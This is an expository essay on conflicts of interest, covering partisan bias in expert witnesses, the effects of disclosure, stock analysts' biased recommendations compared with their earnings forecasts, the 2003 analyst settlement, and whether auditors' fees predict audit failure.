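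Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the principal's gains, and some the chance of future business. The type of pay did not detectably change their private estimates, though with only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It did change their public advice. About half of the agents paid a fixed fee or a share of the gains endorsed their principal's valuation unchanged, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did, and most of the changes they suggested made the valuation more extreme.

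In a third experiment, everyone received a fixed fee, but sellers' agents still gave private estimates $5.2 million higher than buyers' agents did. Letting agents get to know their principals did not detectably widen the gap. The agents were also overconfident: 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were right.

These results show that a partisan role can change what people believe, but besides being hired, the agents had seen their principal's valuation and argued a position in public. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the principals' figures, but someone who had just announced $18 million might repeat it privately rather than rethink it for $3. An auditor who never argues her client's case may be swayed less than these agents were.

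The amount a client pays could affect a rating agency's verdicts even if every analyst were sincere, because the agency can give its largest clients to its most lenient analysts. This could explain why agencies' ratings in India became more generous as consulting fees rose, even though pay has only a weak effect on private estimates.

### How much room the method leaves

Motivated judgement needs ambiguity. Scoring the PCL-R, for example, involves deciding whether an offender is "glib". Murrie's experts also used the Static-99R, a more structured test of the risk of reoffending, and their loyalty affected those scores less. Short puts these effects at 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, and RSOL Wisconsin reports that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

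A structured test can also shift an expert's discretion from scoring to interpretation. Two experts may agree on a score but compare it with different groups of offenders, so that it looks high in one report and low in the other. A study by Chevalier and colleagues found signs of this in real cases, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Experts reported and interpreted scores in ways that suited the side that usually hired them. Drug trials show a similar pattern, as conclusions match results less well in industry-funded trials than in others.

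Clear evidence also leaves less room for bias. McAuliff and Arter asked 25 experts to review a police interview with a child, and the experts' comments favoured whichever side had hired them. The researchers concluded that such bias is more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose title suggests the opposite.

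Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an ambiguous child-abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Those hired by the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer rated it at about 27. The difference among the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but those hired by the defence put significantly more emphasis on evidence against the allegation.

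The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could easily have missed a real effect. German experts must also rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible, which may have kept everyone's ratings low and left little room for loyalty to affect them. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that used the same hiring letters. Sauerland and colleagues found the bias, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not. The letters contained arguments for the hiring side, so even when the bias appears, it could reflect persuasion rather than loyalty.

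Attempts to correct the bias in experts' reasoning have mostly failed. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this did not reduce the bias. Short found that information about an expert witness's duty to the court did not reduce it either, though that test had only 38 participants. Limiting what evaluators have to decide looks more promising than asking them to be objective.

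### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, leaves the incentive in place and relies on the audience to allow for it. In a 2005 article summarised by Decision Science News, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued that disclosure can backfire. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that he has given fair warning and is free to exaggerate. He may also exaggerate to make up for the scepticism he expects, while listeners discount his advice too little.

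Disclosing a commission helps a buyer only if she discounts the advice by more than the adviser inflates it in response. In an invented example, an adviser overstates the value of a house by $4,000 when his commission is secret and by $8,000 when he has to disclose it. If the buyer subtracts only $2,000 after the disclosure, her estimate is $6,000 too high instead of $4,000. One reason people subtract too little is anchoring, the tendency of a number to influence later judgements even when people have reason to ignore it. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* notes that bad advice is therefore hard to undo once someone has heard it.

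When experts disclose a conflict to an official instead of the public, the official may also have an interest in the outcome. Researchers with US federal grants report their conflicts to their own universities, which may want the research to go ahead. In *What's It To Me?*, Bruton and Sacco asked more than 200 people to judge hypothetical conflicts in research. Those who believed they had a small personal interest in letting the work proceed were more lenient.

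### How readers react to a conflict

Doctors discount industry research when someone points out the funding. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 US physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in rigour and listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or didn't mention a funder. Physicians trusted rigorous trials more, but trusted industry trials less at every level of rigour. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) report in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* that the physicians were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry trial as after an NIH one.

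The participants knew that the study was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out. In two studies that concealed their purpose, participants discounted industry-funded research little or not at all. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate an invented trial. On a ten-point scale, its credibility averaged 4.64 with industry funding disclosed and 4.76 without. Yet when asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results.

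Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested summaries of 75 real industry trials on 354 French general practitioners. Disclosing both the funding and the authors' conflicts lowered confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, which could have been due to chance, though the study could not rule out a fall of as much as 1.3 points. Differences between countries might explain part of the contrast with Kesselheim's results, but readers may also overlook a funding line unless something prompts them to think about it.

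Barrios and colleagues measured the discount in economics by surveying economists and a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read a paper's main finding, said how far they believed it, and then learned of a conflict of interest. Their trust fell by 28% on average. That understates how much less they value a conflicted paper than a clean one, because readers who know nothing about an author already allow for the chance of a conflict. A simplified version of the correction is

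value of a conflicted paper ÷ value of a clean one = (1 − t)(1 − p) ÷ [1 − p(1 − t)]

where t is the fall in trust and p is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. With t at 28% and p at 39%, the share of potentially conflicted papers in a leading economics journal, the ratio is 0.61. This matches the study's estimate that a conflicted paper loses 39% of its value.

The result depends heavily on p, the share of papers with conflicts. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Barrios and colleagues put that share at 59% and concluded that a conflicted paper was worth less than half as much as one without conflicts. Only 2% of the economists surveyed thought their colleagues disclosed conflicts properly. If readers suspect many hidden conflicts, the true discount may be larger than 39%.

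In a survey, learning that an author had received $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and $1 million reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated judgement better than outright corruption, because corrupt researchers should distort their results more when they are paid more. But the survey measured what readers believe about authors, not how authors behave, and participants knew it was about conflicts of interest. The effect of disclosure looks smaller in practice. Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Leuz and colleagues in which disclosing a conflict made a medical paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors.

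### Correcting a bias of unknown size

A reader who knows the direction of a bias can improve on the verdict without knowing the bias exactly. If she subtracts a fixed correction from every verdict, and the bias is unrelated to the noise, then

mean squared error = variance of the noise + variance of the bias + (average bias − correction)²

The last term shrinks whenever the correction is above zero and less than twice the average bias. If evaluators lean towards their clients by 3 points on average, subtracting less than 6 points helps, but subtracting 8 is worse than taking the verdicts at face value. The variance of the bias stays the same no matter how much she subtracts, as with the insider who favoured only half his clients.

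How much to correct for a drug trial's funding depends partly on the trial's size. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that Kesselheim and colleagues thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) agree in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*. Among 1,532 trials in three leading journals, they found that industry-funded trials were more often blinded than other trials, and that 78% had posted their results on a public register, compared with 41% of other trials.

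However, readers can check the methods only of published trials, and unpublished trials are probably the largest cause of the sponsorship effect. Some discount is therefore reasonable even for a rigorous trial, but it should be smaller if the trial is large. In the earlier example of a drug with a true benefit of 0.20, publishing only the significant results of small trials raised the average published benefit to 0.50. With four times as many patients in each trial, the average would be only 0.28. Physicians in Kesselheim's study discounted strong and weak trials by similar amounts, Medical Xpress (2012) reports, so they probably discounted the strong ones too much or the weak ones too little.

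A study's method also matters. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that industry funding multiplied the odds of a significant result favouring the sponsor by 1.3 in randomised trials and by 22.4 in observational studies, where researchers have more choices to make. Part of that difference may reflect which products companies study, but a reader who discounted both kinds of study equally would probably misjudge at least one of them badly.

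Disclosures would be more useful if they showed how much control the payer had over the work. In the economics survey, trust fell by 52% when a company had supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12% when it had waived that right. Readers who know only that a conflict exists can tell which way to correct for it, but details like these give them some basis for deciding how much.

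## Why stock analysts' forecasts hold up better than their recommendations

A stock analyst publishes two main judgments about a company. One is an earnings forecast, such as $2.10 a share for the year. Within months the company reports its earnings, and anyone can see how far off the forecast was. The other is a recommendation to buy, hold or sell the shares. It has no such test, because a "buy" rating doesn't specify how much the shares should rise or by when. If they fall, the analyst can blame the market or call them an even better bargain. Since the same person makes both judgments for the same employer, comparing them gives some idea of how much the prospect of being checked restrains a conflict of interest.

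### What a bank gains from a favourable analyst

Investment banks earn large fees for selling companies' new shares, and companies want a bank whose analyst will speak well of them. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys in which about 75% of chief executives and finance chiefs called the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win this business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts' bonuses. A Morgan Stanley memo that became public in 1992 described a policy of not making "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

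Trading commissions also encourage optimism, because any customer can act on a "buy", but only those who already own the shares or are willing to bet on a fall can act on a "sell". Analysts need access to company managers too, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that managers used to deny it to analysts who didn't rate their companies well.

An analyst whose employer does no investment banking avoids the first of these conflicts but not the other two. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts bias their earnings forecasts to get private information from managers, whether or not their employer has a banking business. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that a bank that has never worked for a company may hope to do so. Studies that compare analysts at a company's own underwriter with all other analysts may therefore understate the effect of conflicts, because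 the other analysts have some too.

### Buy recommendations that lost money

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of those sales, analysts issued 214 new buy recommendations for the companies' shares, 112 from the company's lead underwriter (the bank that had managed its sale) and 102 from other brokerages. Over the following year, the shares that underwriters recommended did 5.3% worse than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other brokerages recommended did 13.1% better.

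Fourteen banks recommended both their own clients and companies that other banks had brought to market, and 12 of them did better with the other banks' companies. If both kinds of recommendation were equally good, that many or more would do so by chance less than 1% of the time. Lack of skill doesn't explain this gap, because the same banks made both kinds of recommendation.

Underwriters also seem to have timed their recommendations to support struggling clients. Share prices had fallen by an average of 1.6%, relative to companies of similar size, in the 30 trading days before an underwriter's recommendation, but had risen by 4.1% before other brokerages' recommendations. This difference makes the later returns harder to interpret, because rising shares may keep rising for a while no matter who recommends them.

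The underwriters' analysts may have been sincere. A bank may win a company's business because it values the company more highly than its rivals do, which is the winner's curse. Or an analyst who helped to sell a share at $18 may be convinced that it is a bargain at $14. Michaely and Womack described their findings to 26 finance professionals and asked whether the winner's curse or a deliberate favour to clients explained them better. Twenty-three chose the deliberate favour, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. These are only opinions, but the bankers' answers deserve a little more weight because they reflected badly on their own trade.

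*Conflict or Credibility* defends the practice, arguing that a bank's favourable research could credibly signal good inside news that the company could not announce itself without too much legal risk. If so, investors should have reacted more strongly to underwriters' recommendations than to other brokerages', and the shares should not have lagged afterwards. In Michaely and Womack's sample, prices rose by 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% around another brokerage's. That difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and the shares that underwriters recommended did lag afterwards.

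In a broader comparison covering January 1996 to June 2003, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that independent firms' buy recommendations beat investment banks' by 3.1 hundredths of a percentage point a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year (*Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*). The banks did better with their hold and sell recommendations, by about 4 points a year according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*.

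A lower standard for "buy" could explain why banks seem better at spotting bad companies and worse at spotting good ones, though their skills may really differ in this way. Suppose a bank and an independent firm both know that ten shares will return 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10%. The independent firm recommends the five that will rise. The bank recommends those five and the three that will fall least, because those three companies are its clients.

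| | Average return of "buys" | Average return of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent firm | 6% | −6% |
| Bank | 2.25% | −9% |

A bank's "buy" recommendations do worse than an independent firm's because they include some weaker companies that are the bank's clients. The shares the bank declines to recommend fall further than those an independent firm declines to recommend, because only the worst are left. So a bank can know as much as an independent firm and still give worse advice on what to buy.

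The banks' poor results with buy recommendations came mostly after technology shares peaked in 2000, according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*. That is when a reluctance to downgrade would have cost customers most. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found such a reluctance in data from 1994 to 2002. Analysts whose bank had recently helped sell a company's shares waited 81 days longer than others to downgrade a "strong buy", but the timing of their earnings forecast revisions differed from other analysts' by less than three days.

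### Forecasts that bend less, and sometimes downwards

Bank analysts' earnings forecasts compare much better with those of independent analysts than their recommendations do. *Do Non-Investment Bank Analysts Make Better Earnings Forecasts?* (Jacob, Rock and Weber, 2008) weighs banks' advantages in resources and information against their conflicts of interest, and finds that bank analysts forecast earnings more accurately than independent analysts. *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* reports that Gu and Xue found the same that year.

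However, forecasts are biased too. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) reports that in a sample of large US companies from 1980 to 2005, forecasts of annual earnings were too high by an average of 2.7% of the share price, or $1.08 on a $40 share. Bank analysts' forecasts therefore compare well with those of other analysts, but less well with actual earnings.

Conflicts of interest seem to bias forecasts more when nobody can check them for years. Michaely and Womack cite two studies of underwriters' analysts. Dugar and Nathan found that these analysts' earnings forecasts were about as accurate as those of other analysts. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that underwriters' analysts were significantly more optimistic than others in their long-term forecasts around share sales.

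Malmendier and Shanthikumar reason that analysts who sincerely overrate a company will be too positive in both their recommendations and their forecasts. Among companies that had recently sold shares, analysts at the underwriting banks gave an average rating of 4.02 on a scale where 5 is "strong buy", compared with 3.87 from other analysts. Yet the underwriters' analysts forecast annual earnings that were seven cents a share lower on average. When an underwriter's analyst gave an especially positive recommendation, that analyst's forecast for the same company tended to be lower than other analysts'. Analysts without an underwriting connection did not show this pattern.

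A wish to please the company can explain why an analyst would be positive about its shares but pessimistic about its earnings. Sincere optimism can't easily explain that combination. Managers like to announce earnings that beat the forecast, so they want analysts to be cautious just before the announcement. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite research showing that forecasts tend to be too high early in the year and too low near the end. The low forecasts are also a favour to the company, but analysts can do that favour by being only a few cents out.

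Underwriters' forecasts are less inflated than their recommendations partly because analysts expect forecasts to be checked, and partly because a company wants a high recommendation all year but a low forecast in the final weeks. The prospect of being checked probably explains why the favours in forecasts are small, and the company's wishes explain their direction.

Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who do companies these favours, by combining a relatively high recommendation with a relatively low forecast, are less accurate about those companies. The habit still helps them keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

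### Whether better resources explain the accuracy

Banks can afford larger research departments and better-paid analysts, and their dealings with companies may give them better information. *Common Ownership and Analyst Forecasts* provides some evidence on information by comparing analysts who covered the same company in the same year. Analysts whose employer shared an owner with the company made more accurate forecasts than the others, and their forecasts were no more biased. A connection can therefore improve forecasts without slanting them, although a shared owner gives an analyst less reason to flatter the company than an underwriting fee does.

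Banks' forecasts may also be better because banks hire accurate analysts. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000 and found that the most accurate were 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious brokerage. The most prestigious brokerages were mostly large investment banks. If accurate analysts move to banks, bank forecasts will be better on average even if banking connections don't improve them.

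Independence alone doesn't make analysts accurate. Analysts who work for investment funds have no underwriting clients to please, yet a study described in Advisor.ca's *Sell-side analysts more accurate than buy-side* found them less accurate than analysts at brokerages. One suggested reason is that brokerages compare their analysts with those at other firms and pay them accordingly, while the fund manager in the study made no such comparison. The study covered only one fund manager, so its analysts may just have been less skilled.

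Skill and information should improve recommendations as well as forecasts. The banks Michaely and Womack studied had both, yet they made better recommendations about companies they had not underwritten than about companies they had. The most likely explanation is that banks have an advantage in judging companies, and that this advantage outweighs the conflict of interest in their forecasts but not in their buy recommendations.

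### What an analyst's career rewards

Brokerages argue that reputation keeps analysts honest. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls more than 750 money managers and institutions, and its rankings strongly affect analysts' pay. The managers rate analysts on stock picking and earnings estimates, but also on written reports and overall service, which have less to do with accuracy.

Hong and Kubik found that both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. Very inaccurate analysts were 62% more likely than others to move to a less prestigious brokerage. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were mostly above the average of their peers were 90% more likely to move to a more prestigious brokerage and 38% less likely to move to a less prestigious one. An analyst could therefore gain by being more optimistic than her rivals, though the percentages don't show that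 optimism mattered more than accuracy, because Hong and Kubik used different cutoffs to define the two groups.

Reputation restrained analysts least when their conflict of interest was strongest. When they covered companies that their own employer had underwritten, their protection from a move down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the technology-share boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the ten years before. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model similarly predicts that reputation restrains rating agencies least in a boom.

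Hong and Kubik knew where analysts worked but not what they earned, so they used moves to prestigious brokerages as a rough measure of success. They found similar but smaller effects when they looked at which analysts a brokerage assigned to its most important companies.

Analysts can also benefit professionally from a steady bias, which readers can correct for. Hilary and Hsu found that analysts with steady errors were less likely to be demoted and more likely to be named All Stars, the top group in such rankings. Some seem to forecast slightly low on purpose to keep their errors steady, even though this makes their stated forecasts less accurate.

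### Expert readers and rival analysts

Large institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds also seem to restrain bias in recommendations. Ljungqvist and colleagues (2007), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, studied recommendations from 1994 to 2000. Analysts were more positive than their peers about companies that had a banking relationship with their employer, but less so when the company had institutional shareholders. For companies with such shareholders, analysts also forecast earnings more accurately and changed their ratings sooner after a severe fall in the share price.

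Institutions vote in the polls that rank analysts and decide where to send their commissions, so they can punish an analyst who misleads them. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that investors also press analysts to stay positive about shares the investors already hold. Ljungqvist and colleagues' results suggest that institutions' wish for good advice was usually the stronger influence. However, institutions may prefer companies that are easier to judge, and analysts covering those companies would look more careful even if institutions had no influence on them.

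Competition from rival analysts also restrains optimism, and brokerage mergers provide something close to an experiment on its effect. When two merging brokerages each have an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually keeps only one, so the company loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 shares. Compared with similar shares, each lost about one analyst, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. On a $40 share, that is six cents, or about 6% of the average bias of $1.08.

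The effect was much larger for companies that five or fewer analysts had covered. It also appeared in forecasts by analysts at brokerages that had taken no part in the merger, so the merged firms keeping their most optimistic staff doesn't fully explain it. An ordinary comparison between shares covered by many analysts and shares covered by few had shown an effect of 0.02% at most. Such a comparison is misleading because analysts choose to cover companies they like, so popular companies attract more analysts and more optimism.

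When more analysts cover a company, at least one is more likely to publish bad news. In October 2007, Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer, became famous for warning that Citibank's mortgage holdings might bankrupt it. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others reported the same problems only after she had. Companies can't easily keep every analyst quiet, because the more of them stay silent, the more one gains by speaking up. Competition had the opposite effect when Fitch entered credit rating, but there borrowers could hire the new agency to rate them.

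Competition seems to reduce bias only in the kinds of judgment that a competitor also offers. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, studied Estimize, a website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. After Estimize added a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for it became less biased and more accurate, compared with those for similar companies. Their longer-term forecasts and recommendations did not become less biased, so analysts did not become more honest in general. The bias in these may have persisted because they are harder to check, or because Estimize offered no alternative to them.

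### Who discounts the advice and who loses by it

Malmendier and Shanthikumar classified trades under $20,000 as those of small, individual investors and trades over $50,000 as those of large, institutional ones. Large investors corrected for inflated recommendations. They tended to sell after a "hold" and did not react to a "buy". Small investors bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". When the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's securities, only large investors discounted the recommendation further.

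An analyst can therefore inflate a recommendation without misleading the most valuable customers, but cannot do the same with a forecast. Large investors traded in the direction of a forecast change, so a wrong forecast could hurt them. Small investors bought whether a forecast was raised or lowered, so analysts did not need to inflate forecasts to win their business.

Some large investors may not need the published recommendation. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, describe research in which analysts issue overly optimistic recommendations that prompt the public to trade, but give useful information to a few fund managers they know.

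Large investors discount underwriters' recommendations, but this doesn't fully protect everyone else. If it did, share prices would already allow for the bias, and people who followed underwriters' advice would earn ordinary returns. In Michaely and Womack's study, however, the shares that underwriters recommended underperformed over the following year. The loss falls mainly on people who take "buy" literally and have the least opportunity to learn that it often means "hold".

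### The 2003 settlement

After the technology boom collapsed, US authorities reached a settlement over analysts' conflicts of interest that eventually covered twelve investment banks. It restricted communication between analysts and investment bankers. The banks also had to give their customers research from at least three independent firms and publish how many of their recommendations were positive, neutral or negative.

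Any improvement after 2003 is hard to attribute to the settlement alone. Regulators introduced other rules for analysts at about the same time (Madureira, 2004), and the market crash and public scandal had given brokerages their own reasons to be careful.

Better evidence comes from the JOBS Act of 2012, which loosened some of the restrictions. It let certain analysts take a larger part in companies' initial public offerings (IPOs) but kept the limits on how banks could pay them. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) found that these analysts' first reports were more optimistic and less accurate, and moved share prices less. Investors who bought after the reports lost over 3% of their money by the company's next earnings announcement, while the companies, analysts and banks appeared to gain.

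The pay rules had not changed, so contact with the deal alone seems to have worsened the analysts' work. That fits the experiments on motivated judgement, in which people who had argued a client's case came to believe it. It also fits deliberate favours, which are easier to arrange when analysts and bankers work together. In either case, access to the company did not make these analysts' forecasts as accurate as bank analysts' forecasts usually are. The bias that comes from helping to sell a company's shares may outweigh the benefit of the information an analyst gains.

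The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nevertheless agreed on December 5, 2025, to the banks' request to drop the settlement's remaining conditions, subject to court approval, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) reports the banks' argument that other rules had made the conditions unnecessary. The main one is Rule 2241, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, adopted in 2015 to address the same conflicts at all registered brokerages. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the settlement's requirements outdated and costly, according to XBRL International's *SEC moves on from Wall Street research settlement* (2025).

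The change should matter little if Rule 2241 keeps analysts out of share sales as effectively as the settlement did. If the rule lets them work more closely with bankers, the JOBS Act results suggest that their reports on new companies will get worse. Small investors would probably bear most of the losses.

### Research that the company pays for

Many small companies attract no analysts, and some pay a research firm to cover them. This creates the same direct conflict as issuer-pay credit ratings, because the company being judged can stop paying. There is little evidence on how this affects the research. CXO Advisory, an investment research website, lists pressure to favour sponsoring companies among the conflicts that studies have found to affect analysts' work, but this doesn't show how large the effect is.

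The other restraints are also likely to be weak for these companies, which have few other analysts to contradict the paid one and often few institutional shareholders to complain. Hong and Kacperczyk found that losing a rival analyst raised bias most in thinly covered companies like these. A paid report's forecast of this year's earnings can still be checked against results within months, so it probably deserves more trust than the report's opinion of the shares. A fixed fee paid in advance would stop the company from withholding payment for an unwelcome report, but the research firm would still have a reason to please the company in order to win the next contract.

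## Why auditors' fees are a weak guide to audit failure

Every listed company pays for its own audit, whereas few pay for research on their own shares. The auditor certifies that the accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no material misstatements, which are errors large enough to matter to an investor. It offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, because it checks only samples of the company's records. It doesn't certify that the business is sound, though it must add a "going-concern" warning if it seriously doubts that the company can survive the coming year.

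In the United States, a committee of the company's independent directors appoints the auditor and agrees on the fee, which the company pays. Shareholders usually vote on the choice of auditor. If this payment corrupted audits, one might expect the companies that pay their auditors most to have the most audit failures. Researchers have looked for this pattern for decades without clearly finding it.

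### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

Linda DeAngelo's 1981 paper *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* divides the quality of an audit into two parts:

audit quality = chance of finding a misstatement × chance of reporting it once found

An auditor needs skill, effort and knowledge of the client to find a misstatement, and independence to report it. If she finds 80% of misstatements and reports 90% of those, she exposes 72% of all misstatements. Being paid by the client mainly threatens the reporting, although an auditor who talks herself into accepting the client's figures may also fail to recognize a misstatement when she sees it.

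DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have more to lose by indulging a client. Like a rating agency, an auditor weighs one client's future fees against the risk of being caught and losing others. Those future fees are valuable because the first audit, in which the auditor has to learn the business, costs more than later ones. When all clients are equally profitable, giving in to one of them loses money on average if

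number of other clients × chance of detection × share of them that would leave > 1

Suppose an auditor that gives in to a client has a 5% chance of being caught, and a fifth of its other clients would leave if it were. Giving in would then benefit a firm with fewer than 100 other clients, but a firm with 1,000 would expect to lose ten clients to keep one.

A 1998 study, as summarised by the research database SciSpace, found that companies with auditors outside the six largest firms used more accounting adjustments that raised their profits. But large auditors also have different clients. When Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) compared clients of similar size and performance, most of the largest firms' apparent advantage disappeared.

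The argument also treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. That was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm had good reason to be strict. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended much more on Enron than the firm's revenue did.

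Demetrios Logothetis, chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects auditors, blames Andersen's audit failure at Enron on how the firm made decisions (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). He says Andersen gave each partner the final say on a client's accounting, so the Enron partner could ignore the firm's technical experts when they told him the right treatment. On his account, Andersen had found the problem but failed to report it.

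### The dispute over consulting fees

Enron's collapse made auditors' consulting work seem like an obvious cause of audit failure. An auditor that also sells a client tax advice or computer systems has more to lose if the client leaves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

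The best-known evidence for the ban came from *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002), which used fees that US companies disclosed in early 2001. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services had larger "discretionary accruals" and were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures.

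Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet turned into cash, such as a sale for which the customer will pay next year. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from facts such as its sales growth and equipment, and call the remainder discretionary. A large remainder may mean that managers have manipulated profits or that the prediction was poor.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, argued that predictions of a company's normal accruals should account for its performance. A company doing unusually well or badly tends to have unusual accruals, and it may also need more advice, so consulting and accruals could rise together even if the auditor were strict. When they adjusted accruals for performance, their results changed, and they found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. They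 concluded that there was no systematic evidence that auditors had given up their independence.

Even the original findings were mixed. The working paper, *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services* (2002), found no link between consulting fees and meeting earnings targets other than analysts' forecasts. It also found that companies paying higher fees for the audit itself showed fewer signs of managed earnings. If dependence on the client's money were the only influence, a dollar of audit fees should do as much harm as a dollar of consulting fees. But higher audit fees may also pay for more checking, which would offset the harm.

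DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied an outcome that is harder to explain away, the going-concern warning. Troubled clients don't want one because it can frighten lenders and hasten their failure. Yet among financially distressed companies, auditors who earned higher non-audit fees were no less likely to issue a warning. The researchers suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the fees.

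Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected figures already published, with similar companies that had not. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit work had no significant link with restatements, although Congress had banned auditors from selling either service. Higher fees for unspecified services were associated with more restatements. Higher tax fees were associated with fewer, possibly because an auditor who does a company's taxes learns things that help in the audit.

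*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a review of 40 years of research, found no "smoking gun" connecting consulting with audit failures. But it found that consulting makes auditors look less independent, and that companies paying their auditors large non-audit fees had significantly lower share prices. Investors may have trusted those companies' accounts less because of a danger that researchers couldn't detect or one that didn't exist.

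### Why finding no effect settles little

All these studies compare auditors who receive more money from a client with auditors who receive less, and none includes an auditor whom the client doesn't pay. Suppose every auditor stays silent about 30% of the misstatements it finds because the client could replace it, and consulting fees make no further difference. A study of consulting fees would correctly find no effect, but it would miss the effect of being paid by the client at all. Moore and colleagues' experiment suggests that such an effect exists, since merely reading that the company had hired them made auditors more likely to approve its accounts.

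Consulting could also help and harm an audit at the same time. If it raises an auditor's chance of finding a misstatement from 80% to 90%, but lowers the chance of reporting one that is found from 90% to 80%, the chance that a misstatement is both found and reported stays at 72%. Investors are no worse off than before, but they would be better off with an auditor who had the same knowledge and no reason to stay quiet.

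Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. A board that supervises managers closely may feel safe hiring its auditor for other work, whereas a weakly supervised company may avoid doing so for the sake of appearances. Companies that buy more consulting would then have better accounts for reasons unrelated to the auditor, which could hide any harm the consulting does to the audit.

The usual measure of dependence may also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) point out that, in theory, an auditor's temptation depends on the share of its revenue that comes from one client, but most studies and public debate have looked at how a client's fees divide between audit and other services. A client that pays a $5 billion firm $1 million for its audit and $3 million for advice has a high ratio of non-audit fees but supplies less than 0.1% of the firm's revenue. A client that buys only a $200,000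 audit could supply a fifth of a small firm's revenue.

Total fees are also hard to interpret. *Do clients get what they pay for* (2018) separates the premium that some audit firms charge all their clients from any extra that a particular client pays. Only the firm-wide premium was associated with better audits, so an unusually high fee doesn't by itself indicate either a bribe or a more careful audit.

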